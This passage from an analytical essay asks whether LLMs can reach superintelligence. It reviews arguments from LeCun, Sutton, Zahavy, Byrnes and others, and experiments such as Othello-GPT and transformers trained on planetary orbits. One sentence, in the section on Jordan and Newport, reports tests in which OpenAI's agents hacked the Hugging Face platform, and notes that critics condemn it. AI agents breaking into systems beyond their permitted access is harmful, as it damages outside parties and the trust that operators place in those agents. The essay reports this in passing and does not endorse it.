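LeCun supports the second premise with a calculation described in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through vision alone.

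LeCun's calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much a learner can gain from data. One moment of a child's vision is almost identical to the next, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. Children born blind also learn how objects behave, so visual data cannot be essential. LeCun therefore has to argue that text leaves out facts about space, force and cause that a planner needs and could not infer from what text does include.

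Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, state that claim formally. A language model learns the probability of the next token x given the earlier ones, whereas a world model learns how an action a changes a state s:

language model: P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

world model: s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

Text describes the state of the world only partially. "The cup is on the table" is true whether the cup is in the middle or about to fall off the edge, and more text of the same kind may not settle which. Alaswad and colleagues accept that LLMs form internal representations of objects and their positions, but they argue that nothing in the training objective forces those representations to stay consistent as events unfold.

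They also ran a small test with FLUX, a new game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained reinforcement-learning agents inside it, while LLMs played from the text. The trained agents won about 79 percent of games and the LLMs about 11 percent. The LLMs often failed because they lost track of the state or attempted illegal moves. The trained agents had an advantage because they had practised the game and could read its exact state. The test also partly undercuts the argument about text, since the written rules contained everything needed to build the simulator. An LLM that can write and run code could in principle build one too.

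### Predicting representations instead of words or pixels

A system could learn about the physical world by predicting every pixel in the next frame of a video. If the video shows a robot pushing a cup past a window, however, the system also has to predict how every leaf outside will move, which is impossible and irrelevant to the cup. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a short list of numbers that represents the next frame. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) explains that such a model doesn't have to use capacity on changing light or shifting backgrounds.

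Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun as a co-author, built a small JEPA that learns from video and a record of the actions taken. An encoder turns each frame o into a representation z. A predictor then takes z and an action a, and outputs a guess ẑ at the representation of the next frame:

z_t = encoder(o_t)

ẑ_(t+1) = predictor(z_t, a_t)

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the following quantity:

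‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. If training minimised only this term, the encoder could give every frame the same representation and the predictor could always output it. The error would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. The second term, R, prevents this by penalising representations that do not spread out in a bell curve in every direction, and λ sets its weight. Checking the spread in many dimensions at once is hard, so the method projects the representations onto 1,024 random lines and tests the distribution along each one separately.

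A person gives the model a picture of the goal. The planner generates random sequences of actions, and the predictor computes a representation of the state each would lead to. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between that representation and the goal's, samples new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats. Prediction errors accumulate over longer sequences, so the agent carries out only the first few actions of the best one before it takes a new observation and plans again.

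This design comes close to reasoning toward any given goal, because the training data contain no rewards or tasks and the user chooses the goal after training. However, the tasks were simple simulations in which agents pushed a block across a flat surface, moved a cube with a robotic arm, travelled between two rooms and reached for a point with a two-jointed arm. The model has only 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. On the block-pushing task, its success rate was 18 percent higher than that of an earlier JEPA that also learned directly from pixels.

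*Vision-Predictor-Action* reports that V-JEPA 2, a much larger model, needed only a modest amount of robot data to plan how to handle objects without task-specific training, though it has to search over possible actions every time. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), cites evidence that training a video model to predict does more to make its representations useful for choosing actions than training it to reconstruct pixels. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) still regards it as an open question when a representation learned this way is good enough to act on. JEPA has so far shown that a different objective suits short physical tasks, but not that such systems can match LLMs at language, mathematics or software.

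The best reply to LeCun is that his conclusion concerns training on text alone, which developers no longer rely on. Many models now also learn from images and video. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message observes the result of its own action, so it can learn cause and effect, at least inside a computer. LeCun partly grants this. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, quotes him as saying that current AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development.

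That exception is large, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes LeCun as saying that LLMs are "completely useless" for signals from industrial sensors. Even if he is right, LLMs might still design a system that handles those signals well. His argument is therefore much stronger against the narrow reading, which requires the LLM itself to become superintelligent, than against the broad reading, which also counts a successor that LLMs invent.

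The proof that a reliable agent must contain a world model suggests a way to settle the remaining disagreement. If LLM agents achieved many varied, many-step goals in unfamiliar physical settings, they would have to contain accurate models of those settings, whatever their training objective. If they kept failing with the same cameras and robot arms that a JEPA used successfully, that would be evidence for LeCun's view. LeCun does not expect his own approach to succeed quickly. In the Brown lecture, he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

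### Learning that never stops

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed object that language models stop learning when training ends. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, and explained why in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep updating the approximation as its circumstances change. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training cannot do this, so they conclude that it will fall behind.

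A simple example shows why more training data might not help. Suppose an agent can remember only one number and has to predict a quantity that is 0 for a thousand steps and then 10 for the next thousand. If the agent must choose a fixed number in advance, its best choice is 5, even if it has already seen the whole sequence, and its squared error is 25 at every step. An agent that starts at 0 and then repeats the last value it saw makes one mistake, with a squared error of 100, so its error averages 0.05 per step. The second agent does better with the same amount of memory because it updates its number when the quantity changes.

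An agent with slightly more memory could store the rule "switch after a thousand steps" and never need to update. According to the big world hypothesis, the real world will always have more such rules than any agent can store. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because a simulator also leaves out most of the world. Their objection matters little in chess, where AlphaZero's simulator contained every rule, but much more for a company, because its customers, its competitors and the laws all change.

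Continual learning is learning that carries on while a system is in use. This is difficult because training a neural network on something new can overwrite the parameters that stored older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers the problem "totally curable" with ideas from continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of its least useful units.

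Defenders of LLMs can reply that frozen parameters do not prevent all adaptation. In the toy example, an LLM could read the last value in its context and repeat it. It could also keep notes in a file and look up recent events, and its developers could update its parameters by retraining it. This reply is convincing for facts that fit in a few pages, such as a customer's new address, but weaker for skills. A surgeon who wrote detailed notes on every operation, but woke each morning with only the manual skill of a first-year student, would probably not become an expert by reading them.

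Genewein and colleagues class continual learning as an evolution of the present approach and report that many researchers are already working on it. Sutton is confident that forgetting can be cured, which supports their view on timing, because a missing component is a weak reason to expect a long delay if researchers already know how to supply it. Sutton also thinks that LLMs represent only about a quarter of intelligence, but that figure is an impression rather than a measurement.

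Researchers could directly test whether fixed parameters are a serious obstacle by giving two copies of a model the same changing job for a year. One copy would update its parameters as it worked, while the other would have only notes and a long context. If the second copy did the job as well as the first, the obstacle would not be serious. But if the first did increasingly better than the second, developers would have to solve continual learning before LLMs could do such jobs as well as experienced people.

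### The jump to new axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks LLMs lack a form of inference. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that a modern LLM with only the knowledge Albert Einstein had could not have invented general relativity.

The argument relies on a distinction by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case: if rain wets the street and it rained, the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days and wet streets. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result, as when someone finds the street wet in the morning and supposes that it rained. Unlike deduction, abduction can be wrong, since a burst pipe would also wet the street. In science, the explanation may have to be a rule that nobody has thought of yet.

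Zahavy says LLMs are structurally incapable of abduction, the form of reasoning he argues Einstein must have used to reach his axioms. Einstein drew his own account of discovery in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a curved line marked J, for jump, rises from E, the totality of sense experience, to A, a system of axioms. A scientist then deduces particular statements from the axioms and checks them against experience. Zahavy argues that no one can deduce the axioms, because deduction starts from them, and that Einstein could not have induced them, because he had too little data that conflicted with the old theory. Zahavy therefore concludes that Einstein reached them by abduction.

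The historical evidence for the second step is good. In Newton's physics, one mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body and another determines how hard the body is to accelerate. The two are equal, so a hammer and a nail fall at the same rate in a vacuum. By Einstein's time, experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Arthur Eddington measured starlight bending near the Sun only after Einstein had finished general relativity.

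Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. Because the physicist cannot distinguish this from gravity from inside the box, Einstein proposed that the two are the same. This became the equivalence principle, one of the starting points of general relativity. Zahavy calls such reasoning manipulative abduction, or forming a hypothesis by interacting with an imagined situation. On this view, an AI system could do it if it had an interactive world model in which it could, for example, cut the cable of an imagined lift and observe what followed.

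Zahavy thinks LLMs could have done much of the remaining work. They might have noticed that Newton's gravity conflicted with the theory of electromagnetism, and could plausibly have derived the final equations from Einstein's assumptions. They might also have avoided a mistake that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913, when they discarded a nearly correct approach because they wrongly thought it contradicted Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mistake delayed Einstein by about two years.

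These concessions leave a narrower gap than the paper's title suggests. The equivalence principle connects two ideas that every physicist already had, gravity and acceleration, and mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model could in principle replace the jump with a search, proposing thousands of such connections, deducing what each implies, and discarding those that contradict known facts. The exact equality of inertial and gravitational mass would also be a clue, because Newton's theory treats it as a coincidence and a simpler theory would explain it. Zahavy objects that the simplicity of general relativity became visible only at the end, after years of complicated and incorrect equations. This is a good reason to expect the search to be long, and perhaps impractical, but it doesn't show that language models are structurally unable to make such a discovery.

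LLMs also perform everyday abduction when they infer the cause of a software failure from an error message. Zahavy grants that the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap, and the best AI systems now solve most of them. Zahavy's remaining claim is that a new physical theory requires imagined physical experience. Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but one physicist's account of how he made a discovery cannot rule out other ways of making it. Zahavy also limits the claim to the physical sciences, and accepts that in mathematics the equivalent of experience may be the formal system itself.

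The paper is a philosophical case study and does not test whether a model can make the jump. Asking a current model to invent general relativity would prove nothing, because its training data describes the theory. A model trained only on text from before 1907 would be a fairer test. If it proposed the equivalence principle without hints, Zahavy's structural claim would be false. Failure would be weaker evidence for the claim, because the surviving text from that period might be too limited to train a capable model.

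### The abstraction barrier

Lerchner's argument for the abstraction barrier is more general than Zahavy's. Lerchner claims that computation only manipulates symbols, and that an experiencing agent must connect those symbols to physical reality. People have already done this for the concepts that current models inherited. On this view, any superhuman performance by the models comes from speed and memory, not from new concepts.

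Genewein and colleagues argue that, if the barrier exists, rapid gains on benchmarks show that models are mastering knowledge that people have already defined and can check. Those gains would give no reason to expect equally fast progress beyond that knowledge. To pass the barrier, a system would have to form stable new concepts from raw sensor data and use them to make better predictions.

The weakest premise is that an experiencing agent is needed. A telescope converts light into numbers without experiencing anything, and an AI system could choose where to point it. If "experiencing" only means measuring the world, acting on it and observing the result, engineers can build a system that does that. If it means having conscious experience, the argument still needs a reason to think that consciousness is necessary for forming useful concepts. AlphaZero formed chess concepts, which suggests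 that consciousness is not necessary, at least in a small world with known rules.

Even if AI systems could form new concepts, they would face a related constraint that Genewein and colleagues call the embodied bottleneck. A system might generate a thousand hypotheses about a disease in an hour, but it would still have to wait for laboratories to test them. If further progress in AI depended on concepts that needed such tests, recursive self-improvement would advance at the pace of laboratory science rather than computation.

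The suggestion that groups of AI systems might become superintelligent despite the barrier draws on an analogy with human organisations. Companies and research fields achieve things that none of their members could alone, and a developer can add members to an AI group by running more copies. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI systems in operation could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would become more than 15 million in three years. The copies could also exchange information much faster than people can.

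Running many copies of a model helps if the barrier makes new concepts rare, but not if it makes them impossible. If each copy had a one in a million chance of forming an important concept in a year, 15 million independent copies would form about 15. But copies of one model are far from independent, because they learned from the same data and tend to have the same blind spots. A large group could still outperform human organisations at work that needs no new basic concept, such as checking a chip design or searching existing drugs for new uses. Genewein and colleagues therefore say the important question is which kinds of task such groups could handle, and they leave it open.

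An experiment could separate the two possibilities by giving a system raw measurements from an unfamiliar process, without human labels for the relevant quantities, and letting it choose its own interventions. It would test whether the system found quantities that predicted new situations better than any it had inherited, and whether larger groups did so more often.

### An undiscovered learning method

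Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain might work, argued in 2025 that LLMs will stall because they lack the human brain's more powerful learning method. In his view, this should not reassure anyone, because the brain is proof that such a method exists. With essentially one brain design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors' brains had evolved to produce. The design also has to be fairly simple, because it fits into the genome, which contains less than 800 megabytes of information. Byrnes believes that LLMs get their ability mostly from imitating human text, and that they make up for the missing method with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

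For example, Byrnes expects that LLMs will never start a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without outside intelligence to direct them, as groups of people can. Children show a similar independence with language. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared sign language created one with its own grammar, but an untrained LLM that never saw grammatical language would not produce it.

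Byrnes warns that whoever discovers the brain's method will need little more time or research to reach superintelligence. A system that learned from scratch would find it hard to reach human understanding without text to imitate, but it could then go further with little extra work, as AlphaZero did in chess. Byrnes guesses that this last stage would take at most 30 person-years of research, spread over no more than two years, and that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run a human-level system.

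The brain shows that a physical system can learn as people do, but it is weaker evidence that the method is simple to discover or takes little compute to run. The genome limits how much information the design contains, but its 800 megabytes would be a very long computer program. The brain also has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each corresponded to one parameter stored in one byte, an equivalent network would occupy 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. This figure is very uncertain because many connections may be redundant, but Byrnes's estimate is also very uncertain.

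Byrnes believes that LLMs will stall but does not try to prove it. The example of the billion-dollar company makes this prediction testable, since an LLM system that built one without human direction would refute it. The claim that a better method will arrive soon is harder to assess. Neuroscientists have looked for the brain's basic learning method for decades without success, which is evidence against a discovery in any particular five-year period. But computing power comparable to a human lifetime of thought has only recently become cheap enough for many researchers to experiment with.

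If Byrnes is right, the narrow reading of the claim is false, but superintelligence could still arrive soon. Byrnes expects LLMs to contribute to the discovery only as ordinary research tools. If they contributed most of the important ideas, the broad reading could be true even though LLMs had stalled.

### "Science fiction" and missing innovations

Other critics doubt that superintelligence is a serious prospect. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "a science-fiction term" in an October 2026 interview with the French newspaper Libération, published in English in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). Jordan was asked about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns that AI threatens human survival. In Jordan's summary, Hinton argues that researchers have worked out how the brain learns, so they can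 reproduce it in silicon and make as many copies as they want. Hinton then argues, according to Jordan, that the copies can pool what they learn, and that the resulting exponential growth leads to superintelligence. Jordan said that none of these steps was credible, but did not explain why.

Jordan's dismissal is persuasive about the first and last steps of the argument, but not about the middle ones. He is right that nobody has established how the brain learns, although an AI system doesn't need to work like a brain to surpass one. Copying a trained network is routine because the network is a file. Pooling is also routine, since developers commonly train a single model on thousands of processors that each learn from different data and combine their updates. The final step is uncertain because pooling more experience may not produce exponential growth in ability.

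The computer scientist and author Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or even whether it is possible, that it is many key innovations away, and that enlarging LLMs will not be nearly enough. He also dismisses recursive self-improvement as a "trope" that has circulated since the 1960s. The point about scale has wide support, including from researchers who expect rapid progress. But Newport does not list the missing innovations, so readers cannot check how many remain or notice when one arrives. The age of the self-improvement idea is also irrelevant to whether it is true. No machine could write a useful program when Good proposed the idea in 1965, but people can now measure AI's contribution to AI research.

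Jordan and Newport direct much of their criticism at the companies. Jordan describes the employees who resign over AI risk as naive, and the companies' calls for regulation as theatre that protects them from criticism. Both condemn the summer 2026 tests in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which Newport compares to releasing experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. The companies could deserve all of this criticism and still be right about what their technology will be able to do. Both sides also have commercial motives. OpenAI and Anthropic profit from the belief that LLMs will become superintelligent, while LeCun and Sutton have founded companies whose prospects depend on LLMs falling short.

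### Whether past obstacles predict the next one

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers have repeatedly overcome whatever was holding AI back, a reply that applies to nearly all these critics. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several examples. For decades, computers could hardly tell a picture of a cat from one of a car, until the neural network AlexNet far outperformed its rivals in 2012. AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and AlphaZero then mastered several games with one algorithm. In 2020, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write plausible news articles. A companion page, *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, adds that critics used to say LLMs could think only in a single pass, but that LLMs now produce long chains of reasoning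 and revise them.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know that LLMs will reach superintelligence, and they think other approaches may if LLMs do not. In July 2025, they wrote that AI was still weak at long-term memory and consistent planning, and that it struggled with tasks such as playing the video game Pokémon. They expected researchers to overcome these weaknesses too, partly because private investment in AI was more than twenty times its 2012 level.

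A simple calculation shows how much the record can support. When nothing else distinguishes one attempt from another, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed:

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

Researchers have overcome five obstacles in five attempts: image recognition, Go, learning several games with one algorithm, fluent text and long reasoning. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 6/7, or 86 percent, chance of overcoming the next one. If four obstacles remain, the chance of overcoming all of them is 60 percent, because each success slightly raises the estimate for the next. But these five obstacles were chosen because researchers overcame them. Suppose we add two that LeCun points to, cars that can drive themselves anywhere and robots that can do general housework, and count them as failures so far. The chance of overcoming the next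 obstacle falls to 67 percent, and the chance of overcoming all four falls to 25 percent.

These percentages show that the conclusion depends heavily on which cases go on the list. They are not forecasts, since obstacles differ in difficulty and people could reasonably count them in other ways. The rule also includes no deadline. Nineteen years passed between Deep Blue's victory at chess and AlphaGo's at Go, so even with a record of eventual success, another obstacle could take decades to overcome.

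The record of AI progress is most useful as evidence against claims of impossibility. In mathematics, models have quickly passed supposed limits: they solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, and by May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who claims that LLMs are structurally incapable of something should therefore provide a proof or a demanding experiment, and Zahavy and Lerchner have so far provided neither.

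The record gives weaker support to the view that current methods will be enough. Long reasoning was an extension of LLMs, but AlexNet, AlphaZero and the architecture behind GPT-3 each depended on new ideas from people. If the next obstacle requires an idea of that size, the record is more a reason to expect that researchers will overcome it than that their current methods will.

The obstacles that researchers have overcome also had quick, reliable measures of progress, which the remaining ones may lack. AlexNet's designers could check every change against a large set of labelled photographs, and AlphaGo's could count wins. Nobody has a comparably fast and reliable score for whether a system has formed a valuable new concept or learned a profession over several years, so researchers working on those abilities may have to wait a long time to find out whether a change has helped.

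## Experiments on finding the laws behind data

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move around the Sun in ellipses. His geometry predicted their positions accurately but did not explain why they moved that way, and it was no help with other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples. Researchers have begun to test whether neural networks can also get from accurate prediction to the law behind the data. Some train a network on an artificial world whose rules they know, then check whether it has learned the rules. Others train a language model only on old text and ask it to make discoveries that people made later.

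### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid, flipping any line of the opponent's discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on written lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Othello-GPT received no rules and only had to predict a legal next move (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*).

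The researchers then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small model that estimates some quantity, such as the colour of the disc on a square, from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT kept track of the board and that this internal representation influenced its predictions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

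These results show that a network trained to predict sequences can learn more than surface patterns. But while a probe shows that information is present in a network, it does not show that the network will use that information for a new purpose.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (July 2025), Vafa, Chang, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tested whether a network uses what it has learned. They simulated 10 million planetary systems, each a star with up to ten planets, and wrote each system as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. Because a transformer takes tokens as input rather than continuous numbers, the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about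 2 million kilometres wide.

The network predicted orbits very well, even in systems it wasn't trained on. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than from assuming each planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The orbits all followed from Newton's law of gravity:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the planet and the star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A network that represented planetary systems in terms of masses and distances would need only a few examples of forces to predict the rest, because the force is a simple function of those quantities.

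Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further (fine-tuned it) to output forces instead of positions. They call this kind of test an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. They first gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system's planets, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

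They then repeated the test on a larger scale, with forces from 9,000 simulated systems as training data and 1,000 other systems for testing. The network also saw the correct force at two points in each test system, so it only had to work out how the force changed with distance. To find out what law its answers followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a method that searches through many possible formulas for one that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas. One was

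F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which includes neither the star's mass nor the distance. In another, the force rose and fell in waves as the distance increased. None was Newton's law.

The examples contained enough information to recover the law. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its estimates produced Newton's law for all five samples.

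Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks rather than a single law. The poor force predictions support this well, but the five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. Although the paper presents the samples as different galaxies, according to its appendix each was a random draw of 1,000 points from one network's predictions. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so if the predictions follow no simple law, a slightly different sample from the same network can produce a very different formula.

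The study also tested models on Othello, and its transformer predicted a legal move more than 99 percent of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the whole board, the models often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They had apparently learned only as much about the board as predicting moves required. That knowledge still helped them judge which colour had more discs. The transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started from random parameters.

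Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three LLMs from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each LLM received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt described the planet's orbit but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training data included a great deal about Newton's law. The test covered only five planetary systems, and the models had to write out hundreds of numbers as text, a task for which a physicist would use a computer.

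### Networks that do learn Newtonian forces

Two replies appeared in February 2026. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network began training with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned only a rough map of space, without the accurate distances needed to calculate a force that depends on them.

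More data improved such a map only slowly. In smaller experiments with simple waves, doubling the data cut the map's error by about 55 percent, while halving the number of bins cut it by about 60 percent. Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This initially made long predictions worse, because small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into their star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to its own errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

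It still did not learn Newton's law. When the network could see the last 100 positions, its activations contained an almost perfect description of the ellipse, including its length and width, but only a rough measure of the force. It had learned Kepler's geometry. Liu and colleagues then let it see only the last two positions. Under Newton's laws, that is enough to predict the next one when the time step is short:

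next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, a planet that has moved from 10 to 11 along a line would reach 12 if no force acted on it. If gravity pulls it back by 0.1 during the step, it reaches 11.9. With only two positions, the network could no longer fit an ellipse reliably, and a probe could read the force from its activations almost perfectly. The probe's R², which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average, rose from about 0.9 with 100 positions to 0.999 with two.

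This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to calculate Newtonian forces from orbits alone. But the researchers restricted it to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. Every star in their data also had the same mass. If the masses had varied, as in the original study, two positions would not have been enough, because the same position and velocity lead to different orbits around a light star and a heavy one.

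Liu and colleagues also found that the Keplerian network made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, because it was less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the more accurate network would therefore have rejected the one that had learned about forces. Liu and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data. For example, if a second star entered the system, the planets would no longer follow ellipses but would still obey Newton's law.

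Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original test damaged what it was meant to measure, because fine-tuning changes a network's parameters and can erase knowledge the network already had. They trained a network of the same size on orbits, froze its parameters, and read the force with a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. The same kind of probe reached 0.45 when applied to the raw positions, so the network had done much of the calculation of the force.

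Symbolic regression on the probe's readings gave a formula with a 1/r² term, as in Newton's law, plus an extra term that the law does not contain. The readings were off by about 25 percent on average, so the network had learned an approximation of the law.

Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. After fine-tuning, the network's activations carried less information about speed and distance but as much about mass as before. The narrow data could explain the failure in the solar system test, but not the failure in the larger test, where Vafa and colleagues used thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

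Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks had not learned to predict the explosion, and a linear probe found almost no trace of the gas's energy in them. After full fine-tuning on the energy, a network estimated it fairly well, but it had learned to do this during the fine-tuning.

The replies show that the transformer had learned more physics than the original result suggested, but they do not overturn its main finding. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the network would apply Newton's law when a new task required it, and it did not. In both replies, researchers who already knew the law chose force as the quantity to probe for. A scientist studying an unknown law would not know which quantity to choose.

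Mullainathan regards AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as real conceptual progress, but he still thinks that AI models cannot derive a general world model from sparse data, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily on an article in Nature. He proposes judging AI systems by the simplicity and explanatory range of their theories as well as the accuracy of their predictions. The Kepler and Newton networks are a good argument for this, since accuracy alone favoured Kepler.

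### Compression as a test

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tested commercial LLMs on a more abstract version of the same problem. In an interview in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026), Zenil describes the history of science as a history of compression, in which people replace many observations with a short rule that generates them. For example, the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 look random, but a short program for calculating pi produces them. Someone who finds that program can predict every later digit, whereas guesses based only on how often each digit occurs will be right about one time in ten.

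The test therefore asks models to predict and to abstract, meaning to reduce data to its most important features. Its tasks include continuing short sequences and solving inverse problems, in which a model sees a result and must work out what produced it. Zenil's team gradually made the problems more complex, and the models did badly once a problem became even slightly harder. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. Zenil concludes that LLMs patch together things they have seen before and fail when they have no more of these to draw on. He suspects that developers tune new versions to look intelligent on tests designed for humans.

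The sharp decline with complexity is relevant because a system that had found the general rule should handle a slightly longer case. The worse results of newer versions are harder to interpret. They could reflect the tuning that Zenil suspects, or how long each version reasoned before answering, or whether it could run code. Zenil points out that the systems now solving old mathematical problems are no longer LLMs alone, since developers have connected them to software that follows exact logical rules. Current methods include such tools, so a weakness of LLMs alone might not limit the complete system.

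Zenil also defines superintelligence unusually strictly, as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible. Like AIXI, such a system is an ideal that nobody can build. A real system could far exceed every human scientist and still make mistakes. Zenil's view of LLMs is more favourable than the headline results suggest. He told Nautilus that they compress a model of the world and can do some very basic abstract reasoning, and that the case for pattern matching with more data had turned out stronger than he expected.

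### Hassabis's Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. Developers would train an LLM only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Science and Technology Daily reports that several teams have since begun building such historical models, but that the results so far fall well short of a breakthrough like Einstein's.

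The choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907. A complete library from 1911 would therefore include the leap that Zahavy thinks LLMs cannot make. A model that passed would show that it could complete Einstein's theory when given the equivalence principle, but not that it could have found the principle itself.

### Machina Mirabilis

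Machina Mirabilis, a project by independent AI researcher Michael Hla, aimed to get a language model to arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and was originally trained on about 22 billion tokens of text, with a cutoff of 1900.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, lists the later stages of training. The model was trained on more physics texts and on physics questions and answers. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it had to reason about why 19th-century physics could not explain observations such as radioactive decay and the light that hot objects give off.

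One of these observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were a continuous wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact, brighter light only frees more electrons, and each electron gains energy only if the light has a higher frequency. In 1905, Einstein proposed that light arrives in separate packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency:

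K = hν − W

Here K is the highest energy of a freed electron, ν is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant, and W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal.

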